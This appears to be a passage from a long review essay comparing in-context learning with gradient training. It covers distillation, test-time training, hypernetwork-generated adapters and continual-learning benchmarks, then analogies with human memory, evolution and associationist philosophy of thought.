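An indirect question might ask which countries needed humanitarian aid in 2025, without naming any disaster. The result suggests that training a model on its own in-context answers can make it use learned facts much more flexibly, closing much of the gap with facts in the prompt. Augmented fine-tuning uses the same idea. But indirect questions are easier than pure reversals, so the result doesn't show that self-distillation solves the reversal curse.

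Self-distillation took about 2.5 times the computation of supervised fine-tuning and four times as long. It also depends on how well the teacher learns from its prompt. On science questions, self-distillation scored lower than fine-tuning in a 3-billion-parameter model, but four points higher at 7 billion and seven points higher at 14 billion. The trained student sometimes began an answer with "Based on the text..." when there was no text, because it had learned to answer like a model with a document in its prompt as well as learning the document's content.

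On the four questions, both forms of distillation are gradient training. In-context learning provides the target, but backpropagation computes the weight change, which can affect any later input and lasts until further training disturbs it. The change may not last as long as instructions saved in a text file. In *When Skills Remain But Access Fails* (2026), researchers trained a model to carry out workflows without written instructions. Straight after training, it got 77% to 84% of them exactly right, depending on the method. Training on the next set of skills quickly destroyed this performance, and reinforcement learning did not prevent the loss.

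### Gradient steps while reading

Test-time training computes gradients while the model is in use. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) limit a transformer's attention to a window of the last 8,000 tokens. After every 1,000 tokens, the system takes a gradient step on predicting the text it has just read. Text that has left the window can still influence predictions through the changed weights. The steps change only the feed-forward parts of the last quarter of the layers. Each of those layers also has a second feed-forward part that stays fixed, to protect what the model learned in pretraining.

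For example, a model without attention predicts each token only from the one before, so it has no access to the first token when it predicts the third. But if it has already taken a gradient step on predicting the second token from the first, the changed weights carry some information about the first token into that prediction.

Ordinary pretraining is poor preparation for this because it optimizes the weights to predict well as they are, not after a few updates. Tandon and colleagues therefore ran the updates on each training text, measured the loss along the way, and adjusted the starting weights to lower that loss. This requires gradients of gradients, since the starting weights affect the loss partly through the updates. In the small model without attention, updating from ordinary starting weights helped only a little, while updating from weights trained this way worked almost as well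 as full attention. The team calls the method end-to-end because the inner updates and the outer training both optimize next-token prediction.

With 3 billion parameters and 128,000 tokens of context, the model predicted books slightly better than a transformer with full attention and ran 2.7 times faster. But its updates kept little beyond what helps predict the rest of a book, so it was very bad at finding details. It found a passkey hidden in a text of that length 6% of the time, compared with 99% for full attention.

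This is gradient training, because backpropagation computes changes to the model's actual weights. But the weights are reset before each new text, so an update affects only later tokens in the same text, as with in-context learning.

An older variant makes the boundary even harder to draw by giving each layer a small inner model that learns to predict each value from its key as the language model reads. Tandon and colleagues note that if the inner model is linear and every gradient is taken at its starting weights, the layer is mathematically the same as linear attention. The same stored numbers can then be described as either weights or activations.

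### Writing a patch in one pass

A hypernetwork is a network whose output is a set of weights for another network. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, trained one to turn a document into an adapter, the kind of small add-on used in the experiments with planted codes. It works in three steps:

1. The target model, whose own weights stay frozen, reads the document once, and the hypernetwork receives its activations from every layer.
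2. For each layer, the hypernetwork outputs two thin matrices. Their product is a patch, which the software adds to one of the layer's feed-forward matrices.
3. The software removes the document, and the patched model answers questions about it.

Nothing computes a gradient during these steps. Gradient training came earlier, when the hypernetwork learned to imitate context distillation across millions of documents.

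On SQuAD, a test of reading comprehension, the patched model reached 82.5% of the score it got with the passage in its prompt. The hypernetwork made the patch in less than a second. Ordinary context distillation took more than 100 seconds per passage because it had to generate practice questions and train on them, and even a version that trained on the actual test question took about 40 seconds. In a smaller test, distillation with 100 practice questions took over ten minutes per passage and reached 65% of the in-context score, against 87% for the hypernetwork. Charakorn and colleagues expect distillation to do better than the hypernetwork with hundreds or thousands of questions, but that would take too long for someone waiting on a chatbot.

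The exact implicit patches described earlier differ from token to token, but this patch is the same for every question, which reduces accuracy. It may also bias the model, since the hypernetwork may have learned to produce patches that make the model treat whatever comes next as being about the document.

For a long document, the system makes one patch per chunk and stacks them, so the combined patch grows with the text. A hypernetwork trained on texts of at most 256 tokens let a small Gemma model recall a hidden four-digit number almost perfectly from documents of up to about 40,000 tokens, five times the model's context window. This is much better than test-time training did on a similar task, but the hypernetwork had been trained specifically for this task.

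A patch can contain information that the model could not accept as input. Charakorn and colleagues gave the hypernetwork activations from an image-processing model and applied the resulting patch to a text-only model. The patched model sorted photographs into ten classes with 75% accuracy, although the hypernetwork had not been trained on any images.

Most of this work uses small models. *Internalizer* (2026) extends it to DeepSeek v4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, about twenty times as many as any earlier target. With a patch made from an unseen document of up to 4,096 tokens, the model predicted 84.9% of the document's tokens correctly, about 22 percentage points more than without the patch. This test measures how well the model reproduces the text, which is less demanding than answering questions about it. *Internalizer* presents the system as a base for further training. *vSFT*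 (2026) applies a hypernetwork to feedback instead of documents, repeatedly updating an agent's weights from a supervisor's written comments while the agent works.

### One process at different speeds

If a prompt can be turned into a weight change in half a second, gradient training and in-context learning might be one process at different speeds. *Nested Learning* argues for this view. It describes a model as a set of levels, each of which compresses its own stream of information and updates at its own rate. An ordinary deployed transformer has only the two extreme rates. Attention adapts to every new token, which the paper calls an infinite rate, and the feed-forward weights never change, which is a rate of zero. On this view, pretraining is in-context learning with the entire training set as the context.

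The paper's own architecture, Hope, uses feed-forward blocks that update at different intermediate intervals. Blocks that update often adapt quickly but hold information only briefly. Slower blocks keep it longer and can help restore part of what the fast ones lose. Gradient-based rules compute the updates during use, and each update affects how the model processes whatever it reads next.

This is a productive way to design models, and Hope did well in the paper's tests of continual learning. It is less convincing as proof that gradient training and in-context learning are the same process. *Nested Learning* fits attention into the scheme by describing it as the solution to a regression problem over the tokens. Like the invented losses behind implicit patches, this description doesn't make the computation behave like training. A model still uses a fact more flexibly when it reads it in the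 prompt than when it has trained on it in the usual way.

Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Fast and Slow*, use the idea of two speeds without claiming that the processes are identical. Their Fast-Slow Training treats the model's weights as slow weights and its prompts as "fast weights", though the latter are just text. The method alternates between the two:

1. A prompt optimiser called GEPA has the model attempt some tasks. A second, frozen model reads the attempts, including the errors, and suggests changes to the prompt. The optimiser keeps four or eight prompts that succeed on different problems.
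2. With these prompts in place, reinforcement learning updates the weights six times. Then the cycle starts again.

This method needed a third as many training steps as reinforcement learning alone to reach the same accuracy on predicting the output of code and on checking claims that require several facts. On mathematics it was 1.4 times as fast. These figures count only training steps, not the computation used to optimise the prompts. Accuracy also levelled off higher, for example at an estimated 47.4% instead of 43.0% on the code task.

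At equal reward, Fast-Slow Training had shifted the model's predictions up to 70% less from the original model's than reinforcement learning had, as measured by KL divergence. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that the prompts hold details of the task that the weights would otherwise have to store. The smaller drift affected how well the model learned later tasks. When a model trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning was then trained to check claims, its score fell to about 0% within 40 steps and stayed there. A model first trained with Fast-Slow Training learned the second task about as well as the original model did. In another run, where the task changed every 200 steps, reinforcement learning gained 2.6 points on the second task and Fast-Slow Training gained 21.3.

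### Prompts and weights under the same tests

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods on one model, Qwen3-8B. Some rewrite a prompt, some change weights through supervised or reinforcement learning, and some compress context into a small set of added or temporary weights. The researchers trained the model in stages and tested it on earlier, current, and later stages.

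In one series, the model learned to use tools, then to answer financial questions, then biology questions. GEPA, which revises the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged, raised performance on the financial questions by almost 40%. Nearly all of that gain disappeared after the biology stage, because the prompt had been revised to suit biology and no longer helped with finance. Repeated prompt revisions can therefore overwrite earlier learning, just as weight updates can. A form of self-distillation was the only method that finished with all three scores at or above their starting level.

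A second series used facts that had changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. The researchers scored each answer from 0 to 1 by its overlap with the correct answer. GEPA scored highest on the changed facts, at 0.24, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. Self-distillation's score on the unchanged facts fell further, from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO, the reinforcement learning method, did best among the methods that train the weights.

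The ranking changed again when the model had to use a company's annual report, which contains only a weak signal, to predict whether the share price would rise over the next 30 days. Self-distillation reached about 62% on future years, while GRPO and GEPA got worse on those years.

Self-distillation did poorly on changed facts in this comparison, but its teacher was the model from the previous stage, and a teacher that knows only the old facts will hold the student back. Shenfeld and colleagues instead use a teacher with the new information in its prompt. The comparison also covers only one model, with 8 billion parameters, so the rankings may not carry over to larger ones. But we would expect the main finding, that no method was best at everything, if some tasks require a model to keep what it knows and others require it to replace that knowledge.

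Storing new information is also easier than absorbing it. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* introduces ImprintBench, which tests absorption with news, changes to open-source software and users' changing personal histories. It distinguishes six abilities. For example, if a programming library renames a function, a model that has absorbed the change can state the new name, stop using the old one, recognise an indirect reference to the function and combine the change with other facts. It also uses the new name without a reminder when a user asks for a script, and admits when it doesn't know about some other change. Retrieval and training both failed systematically on tests of this kind.

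More elaborate memory systems have not solved the problem either. In *Continual Learning Bench*, which covers six fields, including software engineering and forecasting disease outbreaks, plain in-context learning outperformed systems built to manage memory.

### A border made of several features

The table gives the answers to the four questions for the main methods.

| Method | What changes? | What computes the change? | How long does it last? | Which later inputs does it affect? |
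|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context distillation and self-distillation | Weights | Backpropagation and an optimiser | Until further training disturbs it | Potentially all |
| End-to-end test-time training | Some feed-forward weights | Backpropagation during reading | For the current text | Later tokens in that text |
| Doc-to-LoRA | Added weights | A forward pass through a hypernetwork | While the patch is attached | Any input to the patched model |
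| Hope | Feed-forward weights at several levels | Gradient-based updates during use | Longer in slower levels | Whatever the model reads next |
| Prompt optimisation | Text | Another model's suggestions, selected by score | Until someone rewrites or removes the prompt | Any input that comes with the prompt |

Distillation matches gradient training in every column. The other methods combine features of gradient training and in-context learning, or have features that belong to neither. We can still define in-context learning as learning with fixed weights, and in an ordinary transformer this clearly separates the two. But knowing that the weights changed does not tell us whether backpropagation changed them, whether the change will outlast the current text, or whether it will affect the answers other users get.

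Timescale alone doesn't separate the two kinds of learning either. A developer may keep an optimised prompt for a year, while test-time training discards its weight changes at the end of a document. The two kinds are best distinguished by several features that usually occur together. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) similarly classifies methods separately by when, where and how they update.

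Separating the features also helps to explain some of the differences between prompts and weights. Exact recall seems to depend on whether the store grows with the text. The key-value cache and the stacked patch both grow, and both can return a hidden number from a long document, whereas test-time training compresses the text into a fixed number of weights and loses the hidden number. Later learning can overwrite earlier learning if it revises the same store, which can happen in a prompt as well as in weights.

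In most products, these features still occur together. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* describes deployed language models as "mostly static artifacts". The features would no longer occur together if a provider gave each user a patch of weights made from past conversations. The patch could last for years, but it would affect only that user, and deleting it would restore the original model exactly.

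## Comparisons with human memory and with evolution

People also learn some things quickly and others slowly. Many researchers compare in-context learning with working memory, which holds a phone number while someone dials it, and gradient training with the slow practice that builds lasting knowledge and habits. Others compare in-context learning with everything a person learns in a lifetime, and gradient training with human evolution.

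### Fast and slow learning in people

The comparison with human memory draws partly on neuroscience. In *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) tried to explain why damage to the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, disrupts recent memories but spares old ones. They proposed that the hippocampus stores a new experience at once by changing the connections between its neurons. It then helps to reinstate the memory repeatedly in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, where the connections change a little each time. Old memories survive the damage because the neocortex has accumulated enough of these small changes.

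Neural networks helped explain why a brain would need both a hippocampus and a neocortex. A network that learns new items quickly is prone to catastrophic forgetting. The neocortex can avoid this by learning slowly, with new memories mixed in among old ones, while the hippocampus holds the new ones.

The comparison also draws on dual-process theory in psychology, which holds that people learn in two ways. They infer rules quickly in working memory, and they adjust habits and intuitions gradually through practice. A beginner at chess can work out from a few examples how a knight moves, but may need years to learn to judge a complicated position.

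### Grouped and mixed examples

In *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks*, Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025) asked whether one network with both kinds of learning could reproduce findings that psychologists explain with two systems. They started from an earlier experiment in which people learned to sort items into categories. People learned better from examples grouped by category when a simple rule separated the categories (by 0.47 standard deviations), and better from mixed examples when there was no simple rule (by 0.33 standard deviations).

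In the network version, each of the 64 items had two features, comparable to the length and angle of a line, with eight possible values per feature. In the rule-like task, one feature decided the category, as in "short lines are A". In the other task, the category depended on both features together. The researchers gave the network 32 items to learn from, either grouped or shuffled, and tested it on the rest.

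A transformer that could learn only through its weights did better with shuffled examples on both tasks. When the examples came in groups, training on the second category made it forget the first. The researchers then trained a transformer on 12,000 rule-like tasks with grouped examples, until it could solve new tasks from its prompt while its weights were frozen. Its in-context learning worked better with grouped examples and worked poorly when there was no simple rule.

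When this second transformer could learn in both ways at once, it showed the same pattern as people. On grouped, rule-like tasks it made few errors from the start, so its weights hardly changed and it forgot little. On the other task, in-context learning failed, so errors led to large weight changes, and mixed examples worked better than grouped ones.

Part of this result came from the choice of practice tasks, which were all rule-like and grouped. The researchers' checks showed that this choice caused the preference for grouping. Their tests of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which had no such practice, are better evidence that the preference can arise by itself.

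Those tests used a task from *Curriculum learning for human compositional generalization*, in which people learned where coloured animals belong on a five-by-five grid. Colour determines one coordinate and species the other, so someone who has learned the coordinates for "blue" and "alligator" can place a blue alligator without having seen one. After studying nine of the 25 combinations, 47 of 58 people could place the rest when the examples were grouped, and 36 of 60 could when they were mixed. Both language models also placed unseen animals well from nine examples in the prompt, and did better when the examples were grouped. The models did badly when the researchers rotated the grid so that changing either feature changed both coordinates.

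The shared pattern could still have different causes. In the networks, mixing helps because it prevents forgetting. Psychologists often explain the benefit in people differently, arguing that seeing items from different categories one after another makes it easier to notice what distinguishes them (*Whether Interleaving or Blocking Is More Effective for Long-Term Learning Depends on One's Learning Strategy*, 2025). Russin and colleagues accept that the brain limits catastrophic forgetting, but think some of it may remain and account for the modest effect in people. One could check by testing people on the first category while they are learning the second, which is when the network's accuracy on the first collapses. Another test would be to try the rotated grid on people, which the original study did not do. If Russin and colleagues are right, people should learn it better from mixed examples.

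### Why easy learning leaves little behind

The interaction between the two kinds of learning follows from the update rule. In the toy example at the start, a model with no information gave the correct token a probability of 0.5, so the error was 0.5. If the context raises that probability to 0.95, the error is 0.05, and the weights change only a tenth as much. A learner that does well by using its context therefore stores less in its weights.

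Russin and colleagues tested this by randomly blocking attention to some of the examples in the context, a rough equivalent of overloading a person's working memory. The more they blocked, the worse the network generalised from a few examples and the longer it took to learn the task. But it also made more errors while learning, and it remembered the studied examples better once the context was removed.

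Studies of people have found the same trade-off between flexibility and retention. People who learn with a heavier load on working memory need more repetitions but remember more later. Recordings of brain activity show weaker signs of prediction error when the load is light. One simple mechanism accounts for both the behaviour and the recordings, which supports the comparison with language models.

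The trade-off may also matter in ordinary training. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that a model learns less from a fact when the same document has just stated it, which would be another case of context making the error small. In a deployed model, however, the weights don't change at all, so a difficult prompt has no more lasting effect on them than an easy one.

### People and transformers on the same task

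In *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026) gave transformers and 530 people nearly the same task. On each trial, a participant saw a picture in the middle of a ring of seven pictures and seven digits, and had to choose the digit that went with the central picture. During training, the ring always contained a copy of that picture, and the right digit was three steps clockwise from the copy. Nobody told the participants this rule. They could discover it from feedback or memorise the digit for each picture.

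The researchers varied how often pictures recurred, following the Zipfian distribution that Chan and colleagues had used with transformers. After 150 training trials, they tested the rule on new pictures and tested memory by showing familiar pictures without a copy in the ring. Guessing would give 10% accuracy.

| Training | People: rule on new pictures | People: memory for old pictures |
|---|---|---|
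| Every picture different (α = 0) | 85.7% | 7.3% |
| A few pictures repeated very often (α = 4) | 17.0% | 97.4% |

Small transformers showed the same reversal, and both groups switched at around α = 1. People didn't need to memorize much to get their high memory score. At α = 4, one picture accounted for 139 of the 150 training trials and a similar share of the memory test, so remembering a single digit was enough to score about 93%. The low score on the rule is more informative, because these participants could have discovered the rule and mostly did not.

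Very few people or transformers learned both the rule and the digits from any of these distributions. Chan and colleagues had found that α = 1 let a transformer keep both abilities, but here most individual networks at that setting learned only one or the other. With a different mixture, in which half the trials used varied pictures and half used repeated ones, 31 of 50 transformers and 17 of 50 people learned both.

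The order of the trials affected people and transformers differently. People who saw the varied pictures first learned the rule better than people who saw the repeated pictures first, and remembered the repeated pictures equally well. Transformers did not benefit from either order. They learned whatever the first half of training favoured and lost it during the second half. A possible reason, from complementary learning systems theory, is that people have a second store that protects earlier learning, which these transformers lacked.

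Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield also compared how people and the transformer found the answer. They blurred the screen and let 40 people reveal small parts of it with the mouse. Those who had trained on varied pictures typically looked for the matching picture and then moved three steps clockwise to the digit. The transformer used an induction head, which performs the same two operations in the opposite order, first linking every picture to its digit, all at once, and then searching for the match. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield caution that similar behaviour does not imply the same algorithm.

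### Implicit learning from a prompt

Dual-process theory classes deliberate rule use as fast and much unconscious learning as slow. If in-context learning is fast in this sense, it should look like deliberate rule use. In *Implicit In-Context Learning*, Ma and Xu (2025) tested in-context learning on tasks that psychologists use to study implicit learning, in which people pick up a pattern without being aware of it. They gave text versions of three artificial-language experiments to two OpenAI models, gpt-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini.

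In one language, most of the plural nouns that learners saw ended in "-ka", but some nouns had their own endings. Adults in the original experiment used "-ka" on new nouns 65% of the time when five of the nine nouns were regular and 52% when three were, roughly in line with how often they had seen the ending. O3-mini did much the same, at 76% and 57%, while GPT-4o used "-ka" 42% and 5% of the time.

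The models behaved most like people when they judged whether strings of letters followed a hidden grammar and received feedback after each answer. Both models improved with practice and found the simpler grammar easier, as people do. On a third task, learning which small marker words go with which other words, people improved over the test but the models did not. O3-mini rejected nearly every sentence, including correct ones. Explanations given after many of the runs described comparing each sentence with the examples and rejecting any that did not match.

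So learning from a prompt can resemble the implicit learning that the comparison assigns to the weights. But the resemblance is patchy, and some of this learning may not have been implicit, since o3-mini correctly identified "-ka" as the regular ending in 17 of 30 runs after the plural task. The two models are also old by late-2026 standards. A better test would look for what distinguishes the two kinds of learning in people. For example, a second task that occupies working memory should interfere with deliberate rule use more than with implicit learning, and researchers could look for the same difference when they restrict a model's attention to its context.

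### What kind of memory a context window is

*Position: Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents* (2026) defines working memory as a small-capacity system for holding and manipulating information relevant to a task. By contrast, a context window of a million tokens can hold several books word for word. A model with a novel in its context can often quote a sentence from the middle, while a person who has just read the novel remembers the plot and a few phrases.

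This makes the context more like episodic memory, the memory for particular events, in which the hippocampus is central. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) makes this comparison because a transformer stores keys and values that it can later search, much as a cue brings back the memory of an event. The researchers trained a transformer on navigation problems modelled on rodent experiments. It learned to solve new problems in context by storing intermediate results in its memory tokens and retrieving them to choose its moves. Some of its internal representations resembled those in the hippocampus and a neighbouring region. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) compares in-context learning with both the hippocampus and working memory.

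The hippocampus comparison has a different problem, which is that context doesn't change a deployed model's weights. In McClelland and colleagues' theory, by contrast, the hippocampus stores memories by changing synapses, and the neocortex gradually learns from those memories. In this respect, a deployed model is more like a patient with hippocampal damage, who keeps old knowledge but forms no lasting new memories.

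Human memory also doesn't divide neatly into two systems. *Evidence for complementary learning systems within the hippocampus* notes that people can learn general structure, as well as single events, within minutes, and that the hippocampus appears to be involved. A model's weights don't correspond only to procedural memory, because they store skills, such as producing grammatical sentences, and also facts, such as the capital of France, which psychologists assign to declarative memory.

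Comparisons with memory are therefore most useful for predicting how two learning processes interact, as in the trade-off between flexibility and retention. They are a poor guide to how much a context can hold or how long it lasts. Context distillation could test the complementary systems idea more directly. Researchers could move material from a model's context into its weights in small steps, either alone or mixed with older material. If the theory applies to language models, mixing should protect old knowledge, and the model should then keep the benefit of an ordered curriculum, as people do.

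### Training as evolution

In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Buckman thinks researchers should compare training with evolution instead of human learning. Training needs far more text than a person ever sees, happens in a separate phase before the model is used, and can make a model suddenly lose old skills, whereas people learn from a few examples, keep learning all their lives, and forget more gradually. These differences are less puzzling if training corresponds to evolution, which compressed the experience of countless ancestors into DNA. In-context learning then corresponds to what a person learns after birth.

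Evolution and gradient descent are also linked mathematically. Buckman notes that, under certain assumptions, natural selection changes traits on average in the direction that increases fitness fastest. Gradient descent changes weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, although backpropagation computes that direction far more efficiently.

If Buckman is right, the words a child hears should be compared with the prompt, not with the trillions of words in a model's training data. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro (2026), in *The Darwinian Mind of the Machine*, apply this idea to linguistics, where researchers have long disputed whether children hear enough language to learn grammar from experience alone. If training is a very fast form of evolution, a model that learns grammar in training doesn't show that a child could learn it without inborn help.

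Unlike the memory comparison, the evolution comparison also explains why a new conversation with a model doesn't carry over what the last one contained. On this view, clearing the context corresponds to death rather than forgetting, and children don't inherit what their parents learned at school.

Byrnes prefers to compare training with learning within a lifetime. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), he compares the genome with the code engineers write, using a program that learns to play Pac-Man as his example. The table shows his comparison beside Buckman's.

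| In people | In AI, according to Buckman | In AI, according to Byrnes |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Gradient training | Engineers designing the system |
| Genome | The weights | The code for training and running the model |
| Learning in a lifetime | In-context learning | Gradient training |

Byrnes is mainly concerned with how engineers will build human-level AI, and he expects them to design its learning algorithm themselves, as they designed earlier ones, instead of leaving the design to an automated search that resembles evolution. In support, he argues that people are born with almost no knowledge of the world. The genome holds less than a gigabyte, and only part of that could encode knowledge, whereas the neocortex has more than 100 trillion synapses. He concludes that almost everything an adult knows must come from experience. Byrnes later conceded that the number of synapses doesn't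 determine how much information they store, since a perfectly regular grid of them would store nothing, but he still thinks his conclusion holds under very cautious assumptions.

A small genome could still give a child a large head start. A short program can generate a very complicated structure, and a few inborn biases might make language much easier to learn. But it is hard to see how a genome could contain an encyclopedia's worth of facts, which is roughly what pretraining puts into a model's weights.

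Relative to what it already knows, a model learns little from its prompt, whereas a person starts with a small genome and learns a great deal. At Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate of two bits per parameter, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters could hold roughly 700 gigabytes. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token in the prompt contains at most 17 bits, so a million tokens contain at most about two megabytes. Buckman acknowledges part of this problem, noting that large models have more parameters than human DNA could specify and that a model at the start of a conversation is far more capable than a newborn.

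Byrnes also points out that evolution and gradient training create different pressures to learn. The genome could not hold knowledge of the world, so evolution had to produce brains that learn. Gradient training can lower a language model's loss by storing knowledge in its weights, which reduces the benefit of learning the same things in context. Researchers could test how much this matters by limiting how much information a model's weights can hold. If the limit made models better at learning from prompts, that would suggest that a bottleneck like the genome's helps produce good learners.

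### How predictable the world is

Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025) based an experiment on the comparison with evolution in *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers*. In biology, plasticity is the ability of one set of genes to produce different traits in different conditions. Water fleas, for example, grow a protective helmet and tail spine when they detect chemicals from a predator. Evolution tends to favour plasticity when conditions change often and reliable cues indicate which trait is needed. When conditions stay the same, it tends to fix the trait in the genes.

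In-context learning corresponds to plasticity here, and the weights to genes. The theory predicts that models will rely on their prompts when tasks change during training and prompts are reliable, and on their weights when tasks are stable.

Ku and colleagues varied both conditions in two tasks for small transformers. In one, each of the 1,623 Omniglot characters had a label of 0 or 1 that could flip during training. The prompt showed two labelled characters, including the one in the question, but the labels were sometimes wrong. In the other task, the model saw ten points from a wave and had to predict another. The wave could change from one training step to the next, and the points could be noisy.

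Flipping labels should favour the prompt, because labels learned earlier go out of date. The model trained on 128 questions per step, so a given character came up about once every 13 steps. If each label has a 2.5% chance of flipping at every step, a label learned 13 steps ago is still right only about 76% of the time, which makes a prompt that is right 95% of the time a better guide.

The researchers tested what a trained model relied on by giving it prompts that contradicted the current training task and measuring whether its answer matched the prompt or the task. The results largely followed the prediction. Models relied on their weights when the task was very stable, and on their prompts when it changed and the prompts were reliable. The main exception was with the characters, where models kept using a prompt that was always right even if the labels never changed. Biologists would expect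 plasticity to disappear in such conditions, because maintaining it uses an organism's resources. A transformer may need negligible resources to maintain it, or memorising 1,623 labels may simply be harder than copying one from the prompt.

The difficulty of learning each strategy also affected which came first. With stable character labels, models began by copying from the prompt and later stored the labels in their weights. This is the fading of in-context learning that Singh and colleagues had described. Ku and colleagues compare it with an experiment on fruit flies, in which a wing shape at first appeared only after heat shock but became hereditary over generations of selective breeding. With moderately stable waves, the order reversed, because storing a single wave is easier than learning a method for fitting new ones. To check this explanation, Ku and colleagues cut the number of characters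 from 1,623 to 100, which made memorising easier. The models then began by using their weights and switched to the prompt later.

This is good evidence that predictability and the difficulty of learning determine which strategy a transformer adopts, at least in small models on artificial tasks. It is weaker evidence that training is like evolution. Ku and colleagues claim that the two are similar in function, not in mechanism, and a theory based only on prediction error and simplicity, such as Wurgaft and colleagues', would predict much the same results. The Oxford participants also moved between a general rule and stored answers depending on their training data, within a single experiment that involved no evolution.

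The Baldwin effect, in which the ability to learn during life speeds up evolution, suggests a more distinctive prediction. Individuals that can learn a useful behaviour survive long enough for selection to make it inborn. Ku and colleagues propose looking for a counterpart in transformers by preventing in-context learning early in training and seeing whether the model then takes longer to store a difficult task in its weights. If it did, in-context learning would be speeding up training, as learning during life is thought to speed up evolution. Neither prediction error nor the comparison with memory obviously implies this.

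## Association, inference and belief: an attempt to classify what models do

Philosophers disagree about whether a language model thinks when it uses what it has learned. Stoljar and Zhang (2024) argue in *Why ChatGPT doesn't think* that ChatGPT doesn't. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) reply in *How LLMs Might Think* that language models may think, but that if they do, they probably only associate one thought with another and never reason from one to the next. Their argument relies on the fact that a prompt leaves a model's weights unchanged.

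### From not thinking to only associating

Stoljar and Zhang's argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If ChatGPT thinks, it is rational.
2. If ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational.
3. So ChatGPT does not think.

They call a thinker rational if most of its inferences are correct, meaning that its starting beliefs support the belief it ends with. On their view, ChatGPT's starting beliefs would all be about words. It might believe that "Paris" usually follows "The capital of France is", but they deny that such a belief supports a conclusion about Paris. (One could reply that what people write about Paris is evidence about Paris.) The first premise allows for ordinary mistakes. They defend it by saying that if something never responded correctly to its evidence, we should conclude that it doesn't think, rather than that it thinks and is always wrong.

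Gottlieb and colleagues reject the first premise because an incorrect inference is still an inference. A pupil who makes a mistake in a proof, for example, has still reasoned. They reach the same conclusion on three theories of inference. If inferring means taking one thing to support another, a person can do that wrongly. If it means following a rule built into the mind, the rule can be a bad one, such as one that leads from "rain makes streets wet" and "the street is wet" to "it rained". If it means judging that a new case resembles familiar ones, the resemblance can be misleading.

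An irrational model would therefore be a thinking model. This doesn't fully answer Stoljar and Zhang, who ask when we should credit a system with making inferences at all, because a system that never made a correct one would give us little reason to. But the positive proposal doesn't depend on this exchange. Gottlieb and colleagues point out that something can also be arational, meaning that standards of good and bad reasoning don't apply to it. A rock is arational because it doesn't think, but they suggest that a mind could also be arational if its thoughts followed one another purely by association.

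### Two ways to get from one thought to another

Someone who has often heard "salt and pepper" thinks of pepper when they hear "salt". Mandelbaum and Millière (2025) explain in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationist Theories of Thought* that an association like this is only a causal link, in which one thought brings up the other with no rule or further thought in between. The link isn't true or false, and a person who associates "green" with "toucan" doesn't have to believe that toucans are green.

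An inference leads from some thoughts to a conclusion because of how they are related. From "If it's Sunday, the shop is shut" and "It's Sunday", one can infer that the shop is shut. On a common view, this step depends only on the form of the thoughts, so it works equally well if "shop" is replaced with "library" or an invented word.

Reasons can change an inference. If you tell someone that the shop now opens on Sundays, they stop inferring that it is shut. But explaining that salt has nothing to do with pepper won't stop one from bringing up the other, and neither will an offer of $50,000. Psychologists traditionally recognise two procedures that do change associations:

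- **Extinction** presents one thing repeatedly without the other. A dog that always hears a bell before it gets food starts to salivate at the sound. If the bell then rings many times without food, the dog stops salivating.
- **Counterconditioning** links a thing with the opposite feeling. Someone who likes ducks may stop liking them after ducks have bitten them several times.

A person who was sick after eating lutefisk, a Scandinavian fish dish, may feel queasy at the smell for years. Learning that someone had poisoned that meal gives them a good reason not to feel queasy, but the queasiness remains.

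Gottlieb and colleagues turn this difference into a test and apply it to language models:

- **A1.** If only extinction or counterconditioning can directly change a transition between two thoughts, and reasons can't, then the transition is probably associative.
- **A2.** Only extinction or counterconditioning can directly change a language model's transitions, and reasons can't.
- **Conclusion.** A language model's transitions are probably associative.

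The three philosophers assume that models have thoughts about the world and don't try to prove it. The word "directly" excludes crude interference such as brain surgery, which could disrupt any kind of thinking. Their conclusion is about mental processes, not how the machine is built. Every neural network consists of weighted connections, but such a network can in principle run a program that follows logical rules, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

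### Four ways to change a model

To support A2, Gottlieb and colleagues review the ways people change a model's behavior. Their example of continued pretraining is a toy model trained only on the linguist Noam Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". After "sleep", it always predicts "furiously". Its developers then train it on Wikipedia, where "furiously" hardly ever follows "sleep", and it gradually comes to predict a word such as "peacefully". Gottlieb and colleagues classify this as extinction, because "sleep" keeps appearing without "furiously", just as the bell keeps ringing without the dog getting food.

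The mathematics of conditioning supports this comparison. In the Rescorla–Wagner model, a standard theory of conditioning, an animal learns only when what happens differs from what it expected. If a rat already knows that a light predicts a shock, and a sound then always accompanies the light, the rat doesn't learn that the sound also predicts the shock, because it already expects the shock and there is no error to learn from. The update rule in the toy example at the start works the same way, since it changes the weights in proportion to the error. An extinguished response can also suddenly return, perhaps because extinction adds a new link without removing the old one. This looks similar to what happened in O'Neill and colleagues' model, which could no longer recall certain facts even though most of the original gain in their probability remained.

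Gottlieb and colleagues' discussion of fine-tuning focuses on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings supply the reward. A model trained on internet forums might answer a user with "that's a stupid question". Raters give such answers low scores, and the model stops producing them. The philosophers class this as counterconditioning because the low score attaches a negative value to the response. They argue that this doesn't require feeling, since a negative value can simply be whatever discourages a behaviour.

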